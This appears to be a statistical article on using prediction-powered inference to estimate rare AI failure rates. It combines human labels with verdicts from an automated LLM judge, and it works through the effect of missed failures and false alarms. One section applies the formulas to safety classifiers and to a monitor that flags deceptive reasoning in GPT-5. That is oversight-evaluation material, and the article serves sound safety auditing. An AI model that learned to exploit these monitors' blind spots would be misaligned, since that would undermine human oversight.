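# Why prediction-powered gains vanish when model failures are rare and judges miss them

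## How human labels and an automated judge are combined to estimate a failure rate

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for estimating an average when accurate measurements are scarce but predictions of them are plentiful. For example, it can estimate how common a disease is when specialists review some patient records and a computer model scores all the rest. In the evaluation of AI models, the accurate measurements come from people who read a model's answers and mark the failures. The predictions come from an automated judge, usually another language model, which marks answers at very little cost.

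Suppose a model fails about once in a thousand answers, and its developer, who does not know this rate, wants to estimate it. Human reviewers label a random sample of 2,000 answers, in which they can expect to find two failures. An automated judge that catches half of all failures marks another 1,000,000 answers, 500 times as many, and correctly flags about 500 failures. Do the judge's verdicts make the estimate more precise than the human labels alone would, and if so, by how much?

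### Two labels for every answer

The goal is to estimate the failure rate θ, the share of the model's answers that a careful human would call failures. A human and the judge both label n answers (here 2,000), and the judge alone labels another N (here 1,000,000).

The judge's catch rate c is the share of true failures that it flags, its miss rate m = 1 − c is the share that it doesn't flag, and its false-alarm rate f is the share of good answers that it flags. Medical statisticians call c the sensitivity and 1 − f the specificity. The table sorts answers into four cells by whether they are true failures and whether the judge flags them. It gives each cell's share of all answers and, in brackets, the expected count in the million. Where a cell has two counts, the first is for a judge with no false alarms (f = 0) and the second is for a judge that flags 1% of good answers (f = 0.01).

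| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: failure | θc (500) | θm (500) | θ (1,000) |
| Human: good | (1 − θ)f (0 or 9,990) | (1 − θ)(1 − f) (999,000 or 989,010) | 1 − θ (999,000) |
| Total | p (500 or 10,490) | 1 − p (999,500 or 989,510) | 1 (1,000,000) |

The bottom left cell is the flag rate, p = θc + (1 − θ)f. The judge's precision is the share of its flags that are true failures, θc/p. Precision is 100% with no false alarms, but one false alarm per hundred good answers lowers it to just under 5%, because good answers outnumber failures by 999 to one.

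### What each source gives alone

The human-only estimate is the share of failures among the n human labels. It is right on average, and its variance is θ(1 − θ)/n, which is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the example. The standard error, the square root of the variance, measures how far the estimate typically is from the true rate. Here it is 0.0007, and the true rate is only 0.001. About one in seven such audits would find no failures, and another one in seven would find four or more, giving an estimate at least double the true rate.

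Using the judge alone has the opposite problem. A million verdicts pin down the flag rate very closely, but the flag rate can differ from the true failure rate, θ. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected value of the judge's average, which in the notation used here is θ + (1 − θ)f − θm. As verdicts accumulate, the average settles at 0.0005 for the judge with no false alarms, half the true rate, and at 0.0105 for the other judge, about ten times the true rate.

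A respectable agreement score between judge and humans does not prevent this. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a real judge whose match with human raters would conventionally count as "substantial agreement", but which still produced a highly significant finding that was entirely false.

### The plain estimate and its rectifier

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, trace the method's present form to work that Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-authors published in 2023. The idea is to take the judge's average over the big sample and then use the human labels to measure and remove its bias. Code each human label and each judge label as 1 for a failure and 0 for a good answer. Then:

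plain estimate = (average judge label over the N judge-only answers) + (average of human label minus judge label over the n human-labelled answers)

The second bracket is the rectifier. Each labelled answer contributes 0 to it when human and judge agree, +1 when the judge has missed a failure, and −1 when the judge has raised a false alarm. Two lines show that the sum is unbiased:

expected judge average = p

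expected rectifier = θ − p

The two add up to θ whatever the value of p, even if the judge is inaccurate. But as Song and colleagues set out, the human-labelled answers must come from the same population as the rest and be chosen at random, and the judge must not have been trained on them. A judge trained on the labelled sample will look more accurate there than it is elsewhere, and the rectifier will be too small.

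An invented sample shows how the judge can help. Suppose the reviewers find three failures among their 2,000 answers, and the judge (with f = 0) flagged two of them. The human-only estimate is 3/2,000 = 0.0015, which is too high. The judge's average over the million is 0.0005. The rectifier adds one missed failure in 2,000, or another 0.0005, so the plain estimate is 0.001, which is the true rate. The judge flagged 0.1% of the labelled sample but only 0.05% of the million, a sign that the labelled sample held more than its share of the failures this judge can catch. The plain estimate removes that surplus. If the sample had instead held an unrepresentative number of missed failures, the judge's verdicts could not have revealed it.

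The variance of the plain estimate has a part for each bracket:

variance = p(1 − p)/N + V/n

Here V is the variance of the human label minus the judge label, which grows with how often the two disagree. In the running example, the judge's part of the variance is only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ without false alarms and about 10⁻⁸ with them, or 0.1% and 2% of the human-only variance. Collecting a hundred million verdicts instead of one million would therefore barely reduce the uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty comes from the rectifier, which is still estimated from 2,000 human labels.

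### The tuned estimate and the 1 − ρ² formula

The plain estimate can do worse than the human labels alone. According to Song and colleagues, when labelled answers are a small fraction of the total, it has the lower variance only if the variance of the judge's labels is less than twice their covariance with the human labels. (Covariance measures how much two quantities move together.) When failures are rare, this means that more than about half of the judge's flags must be true failures.

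Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, named this as one of two limitations of the original method and answered it with an adjustable weight λ on the judge:

tuned estimate = (average human label over n) + λ × (average judge label over N − average judge label over n)

Setting λ = 0 gives the human-only estimate, and λ = 1 gives the plain estimate with its terms in a different order. In the invented sample above, the bracket is 0.0005 − 0.001 = −0.0005, so λ = 0.5 would give 0.00125, halfway between the human-only and plain estimates. Both averages in the bracket estimate the same flag rate, so the bracket has an expected value of zero, and any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased.

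Statisticians already knew these techniques. Simulation specialists call the bracket a control variate, a quantity with a known average that is added to cancel noise. Song and colleagues also match the plain estimate to the "difference estimator" of survey sampling and the tuned one to its "generalized regression estimator". The 2023 work contributed a general method that treats the prediction model as a black box.

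The choice of λ is a trade-off, and the variance shows it:

variance = θ(1 − θ)/n − 2λθ(c − p)/n + λ²p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/N)

The middle term is the saving from using a judge whose labels go along with the human ones. The last is the price of letting in the judge's own noise. The saving grows in proportion to λ and the price in proportion to its square, so there is a best weight in between:

λ* = θ(c − p) / [p(1 − p)(1 + n/N)]

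With yes-or-no labels and a very large N, the best weight is the judge's precision minus the failure rate among the answers it passes. When failures are rare, that failure rate is close to zero, so the best weight is roughly the precision. A judge whose flags are nearly always right therefore gets nearly full weight, no matter how many failures it misses.

At the best weight, the variance becomes the human-only variance times 1 − ρ²N/(n + N), where ρ is the correlation between human and judge labels:

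ρ = θ(c − p) / √[θ(1 − θ)p(1 − p)]

With N at 500 times n, the fraction N/(n + N) is 0.998 and can be dropped. That leaves the formula on which most of the later arithmetic depends:

tuned variance ≈ [θ(1 − θ)/n] × (1 − ρ²)

The planning rule in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) is that the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a share of about ρ². A judge with ρ² = 0.5 halves the number, and one with ρ² = 0.9 cuts it by up to 90%. Another way to express this is the label gain, the human-only variance divided by the new estimate's variance, which is 1/(1 − ρ²) here. At ρ² = 0.5 the gain is 2, so 2,000 human labels with the judge give the same precision as 4,000 without it.

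Adding more verdicts increases the gain only up to a limit. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives the example of a survey of 1,000 people with predictions that explain 60% of the variation in their responses. The survey is equivalent to about 2,174 responses with 10,000 predictions, about 2,463 with 100,000, and 2,500 with unlimited predictions. Based on simulations, Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least about 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. These thresholds correspond to label gains of 1.67 and 1.25.

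A different formula would not increase the maximum gain either. There is a lower bound on the variance of any estimate that is unbiased in large samples, and Chen and colleagues point out that when the human and judge labels are both yes-or-no, the tuned estimate reaches that bound at its best weight. If ρ² is low, an auditor who wants a better estimate needs a better judge, more informative scores from it, or a different way of choosing which answers people label.

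### Intervals, coverage and the exact bound

An audit normally reports a range as well as an estimate. A procedure for computing 95% confidence intervals should give a range that contains the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples. Its coverage is how often the range actually contains that value.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested intervals on machine-translation data that already had human scores, so they could treat the average human score as the truth. They drew repeated samples, using the human scores for 20 to 200 items and only an automatic metric for 800 more. Intervals based on GEMBA alone, a metric built on a language model, were very narrow and contained the truth only about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals, which combined GEMBA with the human scores, contained the truth close to 95% of the time and were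 still narrower than intervals based on human scores alone.

Most such intervals rely on a normal approximation. The central limit theorem states that the average of many independent measurements varies from sample to sample in roughly a bell curve, so the interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept this for benchmarks with thousands of questions. When failures are rare, though, the approximation depends on how many failures the sample contains. If it contains none, the human-only interval has zero width, as if the model could never fail.

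For a simple count of failures, the exact binomial bound, or Clopper–Pearson upper limit, avoids the approximation. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a sample of n answers would show the observed number of failures or fewer exactly 5% of the time. Two failures in 2,000 answers give an upper limit of about 0.0031, three times the observed rate.

If the reviewers find no failures in n answers, the upper limit on the failure rate is the rate u at which there would be a 5% chance of all n answers being good. That chance is (1 − u)ⁿ, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the form in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*. For large n, this is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations without any deaths or complications, and credited it to Hanley.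 For 2,000 answers with no failures, the limit is 0.0015, so a developer can claim a failure rate below 1.5 in a thousand but not below 1 in a thousand from those labels alone.

The exact bound is conservative. In the simulations of *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), Clopper–Pearson intervals always had coverage of at least 0.95. Bowyer and colleagues find them wider than necessary and prefer other methods for ordinary benchmarks. For a safety claim, the extra width seems justified, because an interval with less than its stated coverage may lead evaluators to pass a model that fails too often.

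However, the bound applies to a single count. The plain and tuned estimates combine averages from two samples, and their standard intervals again use the normal approximation.

### The promise of 2023

Angelopoulos and colleagues write in their abstract that the tuned version gives intervals that "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". In the text, they call tuning "essentially never worse" than either the human-only or the plain method. Gao and colleagues have since repeated the claim for AI evaluation, writing that under the best λ the method is never worse than human-only evaluation, even with a highly biased or weakly informative metric.

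With the best weight λ, the tuned estimate has lower variance than the human-only estimate unless human and judge labels are uncorrelated, in which case the two estimates are the same. But the best weight depends on quantities the audit is meant to measure, so in practice analysts estimate λ from the same human labels. The proofs that this does not make the estimate worse, and that the intervals reach their stated coverage, hold in the limit as the number of labels grows.

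The supporting simulation for averages in *PPI++* also used favorable conditions. The outcomes followed a bell curve, and each of the 10,000 predictions was the true outcome plus low, medium or high noise (ρ² of about 0.99, 0.5 and 0.2). Tuning matched the better of the two other methods at low and high noise and beat both at medium noise. In such data, every labelled case carries some information about how well the predictions track the truth. In the audit described here, about 1,998 of the 2,000 human labels are zeros, so nearly all the sample's information about the judge's misses comes from the other two. The cases below test whether tuned intervals "always improve" on human labels alone in this audit, and by enough to justify a million verdicts.

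## An audit in which the judge misses half the failures and raises no false alarms

Missed failures and false alarms affect the estimate very differently, so it helps to consider them separately. The judge in this audit catches half of all failures and never flags a good answer (c = m = 0.5, f = 0). The auditors have 2,000 human labels and the judge's verdicts on a million more answers, and the model fails on one answer in a thousand.

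Some real judges also err mostly by missing failures. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark of human rights in language models, compared the verdicts of several model judges with human labels. Three of the judges (Grok, Gemini and Fanar) missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, whatever the prompt. Fanar's ratio of misses to false alarms was about 14 to 1 with one prompt, 20 to 1 with another, and about 5 to 1 when the prompt included worked examples. Another judge showed the opposite pattern with every prompt.

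Those ratios count errors on a benchmark, however, and they would change with the share of violations. Suppose half the benchmark's responses were violations. If that share fell to one in a thousand, a judge with the error rates behind Fanar's 14-to-1 ratio of misses to false alarms would raise about 70 false alarms for each miss. A false-alarm rate of exactly zero is an idealization that isolates the effect of misses.

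### The variance of the rectifier

The rectifier's variance is V/n, where V is the variance of human label minus judge label for a single answer. That difference has three possible values:

- +1 for a missed failure, with probability θm
- −1 for a false alarm, with probability (1 − θ)f
- 0 otherwise

The mean is therefore θm − (1 − θ)f. The square of the difference is 1 whenever human and judge disagree, so its mean is θm + (1 − θ)f. A variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean:

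V = θm + (1 − θ)f − [θm − (1 − θ)f]²

Chen and colleagues give the same quantity in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, but write the last term as (θ − p)², where p is the flag rate. Since p = θ(1 − m) + (1 − θ)f, the difference θ − p equals θm − (1 − θ)f, and the two formulas agree term by term.

When f = 0, the formula simplifies to V = θm(1 − θm). In the example, θm is 0.0005, so 1 − θm is 0.9995 and V is almost exactly θm. The variance of a human label alone is θ(1 − θ), which is almost exactly θ. Removing the failures the judge catches therefore halves the variance.

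Counting failures gives the same answer. On average, the reviewers find two failures in 2,000 answers, and that count has a standard deviation of about 1.41 (the square root of 2) across repeated audits. Dividing by 2,000 gives the human-only standard error, 0.00071. The plain estimate uses the human labels only to count the failures the judge misses. The reviewers find one of those on average, with a standard deviation of about 1, so the standard error is 1/2,000, or 0.00050. This makes a standard 95% interval 29% narrower and gives a label gain of 2.

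### The ceiling on the gain

Dividing the human-only variance by the rectifier's variance gives the label gain with unlimited verdicts:

label gain = θ(1 − θ) / [θm(1 − θm)] = (1/m) × (1 − θ)/(1 − θm)

The last fraction is always below 1 because θm is smaller than θ, so the gain cannot exceed 1/m. When failures are rare, the gain comes very close to 1/m. The table gives the ceiling for four miss rates, with θ = 0.001 and n = 2,000.

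| Miss rate m | Ceiling on label gain, 1/m | What 2,000 human labels are worth | Standard error | Interval narrower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 2,500 | 0.00063 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4,000 | 0.00050 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.00032 | 55% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 40,000 | 0.00016 | 78% |

The gain rises steeply only at the bottom of the table, where catch rates are highest. Raising the catch rate from 80% to 95% adds 30,000 labels' worth of precision, compared with 1,500 for raising it from 20% to 50%. An auditor choosing between two judges with no false alarms should compare their miss rates, because catch rates of 80% and 95% seem close even though the first judge misses four times as many failures.

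The ceiling exists because the failure rate is the sum of a caught part, θc, and a missed part, θm. A million verdicts measure θc almost perfectly but contain no information about θm, because the judge gives a missed failure the same label as a good answer. Only the human reviewers can find missed failures, and they still review just 2,000 answers.

Tuning the judge's weight does not help here. With no false alarms, the factor 1 − ρ² in the tuned variance equals m/(1 − θc), so the tuned gain is at most (1 − θc)/m, still below 1/m. In the example, the best weight is 0.9975, and the tuned and plain estimates have the same gain to three decimal places. The tuned estimate has the lowest large-sample variance possible with yes-or-no labels, so the ceiling also holds for more elaborate estimates built from the same data.

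Official statisticians met this limit decades ago. Swensen (1988), in *Estimating Change in a Proportion by Combining Measurements*, wanted to improve Norway's quarterly labor force survey with administrative registers. The registers covered the whole population but contained errors, partly because of late updating. The method splits people by their register entry, uses the survey to find the share in the labor force within each group, and weights the two shares by the size of the groups. Swensen takes the variance of this estimate from work that Tenenbein published in 1970. In the notation used here it is:

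variance = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/(n + N)]

This is another form of the tuned variance. A share ρ² of the variance shrinks as if someone had measured every case accurately, and the remaining share, 1 − ρ², shrinks only as the accurately measured sample grows. In the audit, 1 − ρ² is almost exactly the miss rate.

The ceiling assumes that the auditors learn about misses only from their own human labels. If they knew that the catch rate was exactly 0.5, they could divide the flag rate by it, and a million verdicts would give a standard error of about 0.00004. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes that this kind of correction removes the bias when the error rates are known. An auditor who has to estimate the catch rate from about two labelled failures can correct the flag rate much less precisely.

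### How many verdicts are worth collecting

With a finite number of verdicts, the caught part of the failure rate also has some uncertainty. When failures are rare, the plain variance is close to θm/n + θc/N, which gives:

label gain ≈ 1 / (m + c × n/N)

If the judge reads only 2,000 further answers, as many as the humans, the bracket is 0.5 + 0.5 and there is no gain. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the method, likewise advises analysts to expect little gain when the two samples are of similar size. The tuned estimate still has a gain of 1.33 in that case, because it gives the judge only half weight.

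With 40,000 verdicts, the plain gain is 1.90, and the human labels are worth about 3,810. With a million verdicts, the gain is 1.995, and the human labels are worth 3,990. Going to a billion verdicts lowers the standard error only from 0.0005004 to 0.0004999. The gain rises to 1.999, and the human labels are worth 3,998, eight more than with a million verdicts.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, by Chen and colleagues, reports the same flattening in simulations. With the number of accurate labels fixed at 50 and the number of predictions per label varied from 1 to 100, the benefit rose quickly and leveled off at around 10 to 20.

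That range suits a mediocre judge better than a good one. Coming within about 5% of the ceiling requires N/n to be at least 20c/m, which is 20 verdicts per human label for a judge that misses half the failures and 380 for one that misses 5%. At 20 verdicts per label, the better judge would reach a gain of only about 10 out of a possible 20. Even with the million verdicts of the example, its gain is about 19.3. Extra verdicts are therefore most useful when the judge is already excellent.

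A galaxy survey that Angelopoulos and colleagues reanalyzed shows a similar limit on real data. Volunteers had classified more than 1.3 million images, and the task was to estimate the share of galaxies with spiral arms from a few of those classifications plus a model's predictions for the rest. To reject the hypothesis that the share was at most 20%, the standard method needed 449 human classifications and the prediction-powered method needed 189, a reduction by a factor of about 2.4. With over a million predictions available, the model's errors limited the reduction.

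### Why rarity alone does not remove the gain

If a judge raises no false alarms, prediction-powered gains do not vanish when failures are rare, even if the judge misses half of them. The human-only variance and the variance of the missed part are both proportional to the failure rate θ, so θ cancels from their ratio and leaves 1/m, where m is the miss rate. The next table changes only the failure rate, keeping the miss rate at 0.5 with 2,000 human labels and a million verdicts.

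| Failure rate θ | Human-only standard error, as a share of θ | Plain standard error, as a share of θ | Label gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 4.9% | 1.89 |
| 0.01 | 22% | 16% | 1.99 |
| 0.001 | 71% | 50% | 2.00 |
| 0.0001 | 224% | 158% | 2.00 |

The gain rises slightly as failures become rarer, but both estimates become much less precise relative to the failure rate. At one failure in 10,000, both have a standard error larger than the rate itself. For a standard error of a fifth of the true rate at θ = 0.001, auditors would need about 25,000 human labels alone, or about 12,500 with this judge and enough verdicts. The judge saves about half the labeling at any failure rate, but auditors still need many labels when failures are rare.

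Swensen's constructed examples fit the same pattern, although they assume a labor force share of 55%, while the share to be estimated in the audit is 0.1%. In one example, ρ² is 0.51, and using the register cuts the variance of the estimated change between two separate surveys to 49% of its survey-only value. In the audit, ρ² is 0.50 and the variance falls to 50%.

Bias behaves similarly. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* examines how labelling errors distort the measured share of rule-breaking content. A lower catch rate changes the relative error by the same amount whether violations are common or rare. For example, a judge that misses half the failures and raises no false alarms reports half the true rate, whatever that rate is.

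Some published advice appears to contradict this. Angelopoulos and colleagues work through a yes-or-no example and conclude that the model must be more accurate when the outcome has lower variance. When half of all cases are positive, the plain estimate beats the standard one if the model's error rate is below 25%. When a tenth are positive, the error rate has to be below about 9.5%. At one positive in a thousand, their formula gives a limit of about 0.1%, which few judges could meet.

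Their example assumes, for simplicity, that the judge errs at the same rate on positive and negative cases. If one case in a thousand is a failure, 999 of every 1,000 of its errors would be false alarms, so the strict limit comes from the false alarms. If all the errors are misses and there are many more verdicts than labels, the plain estimate beats the human labels even when the judge misses 95% of failures, though the gain is then only about 1.05.

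The same distinction matters in a medical example from *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. Chen and colleagues planned a study to estimate how common melanoma is in a collection of skin images, 1.8% of which show it. Human labels alone would require 1,334 confirmed diagnoses. Adding 10,000 predictions from the best of three models would reduce this only to 1,296, a saving of about 3%. They attribute the small saving to the rarity of melanoma, which kept ρ² below 0.05 for all three models.

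Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because a rare outcome does not by itself make predictions useless. At the same prevalence, a classifier that caught half the melanomas and flagged no healthy image would have a ρ² of just under 0.5, and about 720 diagnoses would then be needed under the planning formula. The three models' scores separated melanomas from other images imperfectly, and a rare outcome leaves much less room for errors on the common class. With about 55 harmless images for every melanoma, even a modest overlap in the scores is enough to make their correlation with the diagnoses weak.

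### From a variance to an interval

A label gain of 2 describes how much the estimates would vary over many repeated audits. But a developer needs a confidence interval from a single audit, and the standard interval relies on a normal approximation.

Even if the auditors in the example knew the true standard errors, a human-only interval centered on the true rate of 0.001 would run from −0.0004 to 0.0024, although a failure rate cannot be negative. The plain interval with the same center would run from 0.00002 to 0.00198, so its lower end is barely above zero. Real auditors also have to estimate the standard error from the missed failures in their sample, and they can expect to find only one. The variances above are therefore a guide to how much the judge can help in large samples, but they do not yet give an interval that a developer could trust.

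## The same audit when the judge also flags one good answer in a hundred

Suppose the judge still catches half of all failures but now also flags 1% of good answers (c = m = 0.5, f = 0.01). Only about 500 of the 10,490 flags in the million verdicts are real failures, even though a 1% false-alarm rate would count as strict in most settings. Among the 2,000 human-labelled answers, the reviewers can expect to find one failure that the judge missed and 20 good answers that it flagged.

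### How false alarms swamp the rectifier

Putting these rates into the formula for the rectifier's variance gives:

V = 0.0005 + 0.00999 − (0.0005 − 0.00999)² ≈ 0.0104

The first term comes from missed failures and the second from false alarms. The second term makes up about 95% of the total. The variance of a human label alone is about 0.001, so the plain estimate has about ten times the variance of the human-only estimate, and its standard error is 0.0023 instead of 0.0007. With 2,000 human labels and a million verdicts, an auditor using the plain estimate would know the failure rate about as precisely as from 190 human labels alone.

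The labelled sample contains 20 false alarms on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Each extra false alarm lowers the plain estimate by 1/2,000, which is half the true failure rate. If the sample contains 24 false alarms and one missed failure, the estimate is 0.0105 − (24 − 1)/2,000, or about −0.001. Roughly a third of audits with this design would produce a negative estimate of the failure rate.

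### What tuning saves

The tuned estimate avoids this by giving the judge's verdicts almost no weight. The best weight is 0.047, close to the judge's precision of 4.8%, and ρ² is 0.023. The label gain is then 1.024, so a million verdicts are equivalent to about 47 extra human labels, and the confidence interval is about 1% narrower. The 2023 guarantee that tuning never does worse than human labels alone still holds at the best weight, but the improvement is too small to matter.

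The variance that remains after tuning has two parts. The judge sorts answers into those it flags and those it passes, and a very large set of verdicts fixes the size of each group. What the human labels still have to establish is the failure rate within each group. When failures are rare and verdicts plentiful, this gives:

tuned variance × n ≈ θm + θc × (1 − precision)

The first term is the uncertainty about failures among the passed answers, and the second is the uncertainty among the flagged ones. With no false alarms, every flag is a failure, so the second term is zero and the gain is 1/m. At a precision of 4.8%, the terms are 0.00050 and 0.00048, and their sum is barely below the human-only value of 0.001. We know from the verdicts that the judge flags 1.05% of answers, but we have only about 21 flagged answers in the labelled sample to estimate how many flags are right.

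This split also shows why a better catch rate would hardly help. If the judge caught every failure and kept its 1% false-alarm rate, the first term would fall to zero, but the second would grow to 0.00091 because the newly caught failures would be mixed with the same 9,990 false alarms. The gain would rise only to 1.10. With half the failures still missed, cutting the false-alarm rate to one in a thousand would raise the gain to 1.20, and eliminating false alarms would raise it to 2.

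### The catch rate × precision rule

A simple approximation covers all these cases. The squared correlation between human and judge labels is:

ρ² = θ²(c − p)² / [θ(1 − θ)p(1 − p)]

When failures and flags are both rare, 1 − θ and 1 − p are close to 1. If the flag rate p is also small compared with the catch rate c, then c − p is close to c. What remains is θc²/p. Since precision is θc/p:

ρ² ≈ c × θc/p = catch rate × precision

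In the example, this approximation gives 0.5 × 0.048 = 0.024, and the exact value is 0.023. Without false alarms, precision is 1 and ρ² is the catch rate, which agrees with the ceiling of 1/m.

The rule also shows that the gain shrinks as failures become rarer. The catch rate and the false-alarm rate describe the judge's behavior on each kind of answer, so they can stay the same, but precision then falls. Once false alarms make up most of the flags, p is close to f, and the approximation becomes ρ² ≈ c²θ/f. With c and f fixed, a tenfold drop in θ reduces ρ² by about a factor of ten. The next table keeps the judge at c = 0.5 and f = 0.01, with 2,000 human labels and a million verdicts.

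| Failure rate θ | Precision | ρ² | Plain gain | Tuned gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85% | 0.39 | 1.57 | 1.64 |
| 0.01 | 34% | 0.16 | 0.66 | 1.19 |
| 0.001 | 4.8% | 0.023 | 0.10 | 1.024 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5% | 0.0024 | 0.01 | 1.002 |

The judge without false alarms had a gain of about 2 in every row. Once false alarms are added, the same catch rate helps when one answer in ten fails but is nearly useless when one in a thousand does.

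General accuracy scores can hide this difference. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three language-model judges on a benchmark of factual errors in text written from a source. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of good items not flagged. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 when they saw only the text, and between 0.775 and 0.795 when they also saw the source.

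A balanced accuracy of 0.795 means that c − f = 0.59. A judge with that score could catch 60% of errors with 1% false alarms, or 79.5% with 20.5% false alarms. At θ = 0.001, ρ² is 0.033 in the first case and 0.002 in the second, a ratio of about 16, so an auditor of rare failures needs to know the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

### Two thresholds for the false-alarm rate

Missed failures contribute more to the rectifier's variance than false alarms do when θm is greater than (1 − θ)f. For rare failures, this means:

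f < θm, approximately

In the example, the limit is 0.0005, or one false alarm in 2,000 good answers. The judge considered here raises 20 times as many.

Whether the plain estimate beats the human labels is a separate matter. It does so, with plentiful verdicts, when more than about half of the judge's flags are right, the condition that follows from the work of Song and colleagues. Right flags outnumber false ones when θc is greater than (1 − θ)f, or:

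f < θc, approximately

The two limits are equal when c = m = 0.5, but they move in opposite directions as the catch rate changes. The next table shows this for θ = 0.001. Its last column gives the plain gain for a judge with one false alarm in 2,000 good answers.

| Catch rate c | Misses outweigh false alarms if f is below | Plain estimate beats human labels if f is below | Plain gain at f = 0.0005 |
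|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 1.66 |

At f = 0.0005, the rectifier for the judge that catches 90% of failures consists mostly of false alarms, yet this judge still saves a lot of labelling. For the judge that catches only 20%, the rectifier consists mostly of misses, and the plain estimate is worse than using no judge. We therefore can't tell whether a judge is useful just from which error dominates its rectifier.

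Misses dominate the correction when the judge's false alarms are much rarer than the failures it misses. At θ = 0.001 and c = 0.5, a false-alarm rate of one in 20,000 would be low enough. Misses would then supply about 91% of the rectifier's variance, and the gain would be about 1.8. Misses also dominate for less careful judges when failures are common. A judge that misses half the failures and flags 1% of good answers has more misses than false alarms once the failure rate exceeds about 2%. At one failure in a thousand, that judge has about 20 times as many false alarms as misses.

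### Error rates measured on real judges

Published validations of safety judges rarely use the data this audit needs, a random sample of ordinary answers with few failures. But several report enough to show what the formulas imply.

*SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defense for AI models that take audio input, compares an automated judge with human annotators. The annotators labelled 500 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 answers they called unsafe, a catch rate of 98.4%, and 43 of the 314 they called safe, a false-alarm rate of 13.7%. The paper reports the misses as 3 in 500, but the miss rate that matters here is 3 in 186, or 1.6%. Even so, 43 of the judge's 46 errors were false alarms.

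A judge can usually trade one error for the other by changing how much evidence it requires before flagging an answer. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) examined safety classifiers held to a strict false-alarm rate, because filters that wrongly block 10% of harmless requests would drive users away. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a fine-tuned classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe cases when it answered directly but only 13.8% when it reasoned first, although reasoning improved overall accuracy. An auditor who chose reasoning for its overall accuracy would lose about nine-tenths of an already small gain at θ = 0.001, because ρ² depends on the square of the catch rate.

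OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and flags deception. On an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, the monitor had a catch rate of 84% and a precision of 81%. If those figures held in an audit, ρ² would be about 0.68 and the gain about 3. But precision depends on the share of deceptive conversations in the set. OpenAI also ran the monitor on conversations representative of real use, where it flagged about 2.1% of the answers from one version of GPT-5. The false-alarm rate there was at most about 2.1%, even if every flag was wrong.

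The next table applies the formulas to these rates, again with 2,000 human labels and a million verdicts. It uses the upper limit of the monitor's false-alarm rate, so the monitor's gains are the lowest possible at a catch rate of 84%.

| Judge | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Tuned gain at θ = 0.1 | Tuned gain at θ = 0.001 | Plain gain at θ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in *SARSteer* | 98.4% | 13.7% | 1.60 | 1.006 | 0.01 |
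| OpenAI's deception monitor | 84% | at most 2.1% | 2.88 | 1.03 | 0.05 |
| Classifier in *Reasoning's Razor*, without reasoning | 40.0% | 1% | 1.41 | 1.015 | 0.09 |

When one answer in ten fails, all three judges would save a worthwhile amount of labelling. When one in a thousand fails (θ = 0.001), none would save more than about 3% at these false-alarm rates, and the plain estimate would be far worse than human labels alone. At this failure rate, the judge that misses 60% of failures helps more than the one that misses 1.6%, because it raises far fewer false alarms.

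The result for the deception monitor depends heavily on its false-alarm rate, which its flag rate only bounds. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.1% instead of 2.1%, the monitor's gain at θ = 0.001 would be about 1.6.

The melanoma study that Chen and colleagues planned, described earlier, drew on real data with a rarer outcome. It used 33,126 images from 2,056 patients, and the prevalence of melanoma was 1.8%. The three models gave scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, so they have ρ² values, all below 0.05, but no catch or false-alarm rates. For comparison, at the same prevalence, a yes-or-no judge that caught half the melanomas would have to flag about 6.5% of the other images for its ρ² to fall to 0.05.

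The case also shows that AUROC, a standard measure of classifier quality, is a poor guide to the gain. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without melanoma. The three models had AUROCs of 0.72, 0.79 and 0.83, but they required almost the same number of confirmed diagnoses (1,299, 1,310 and 1,296). AUROC does not reflect how rare melanomas are, because it compares one melanoma image with one harmless image at a time.

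### Showing that false alarms are rare enough

Before relying on the judge, the auditors in the running example would want evidence that its false-alarm rate f is below 0.05%. By the rule of three, they would need about 6,000 good answers with no false alarms, or about 9,500 if they found one. With a validation set the size of the one in *SARSteer*, which had 314 safe answers, they could not show a rate below about 1% even if the judge made no mistakes. With the audit's own 2,000 human labels, they could show at best a rate below 0.15%.

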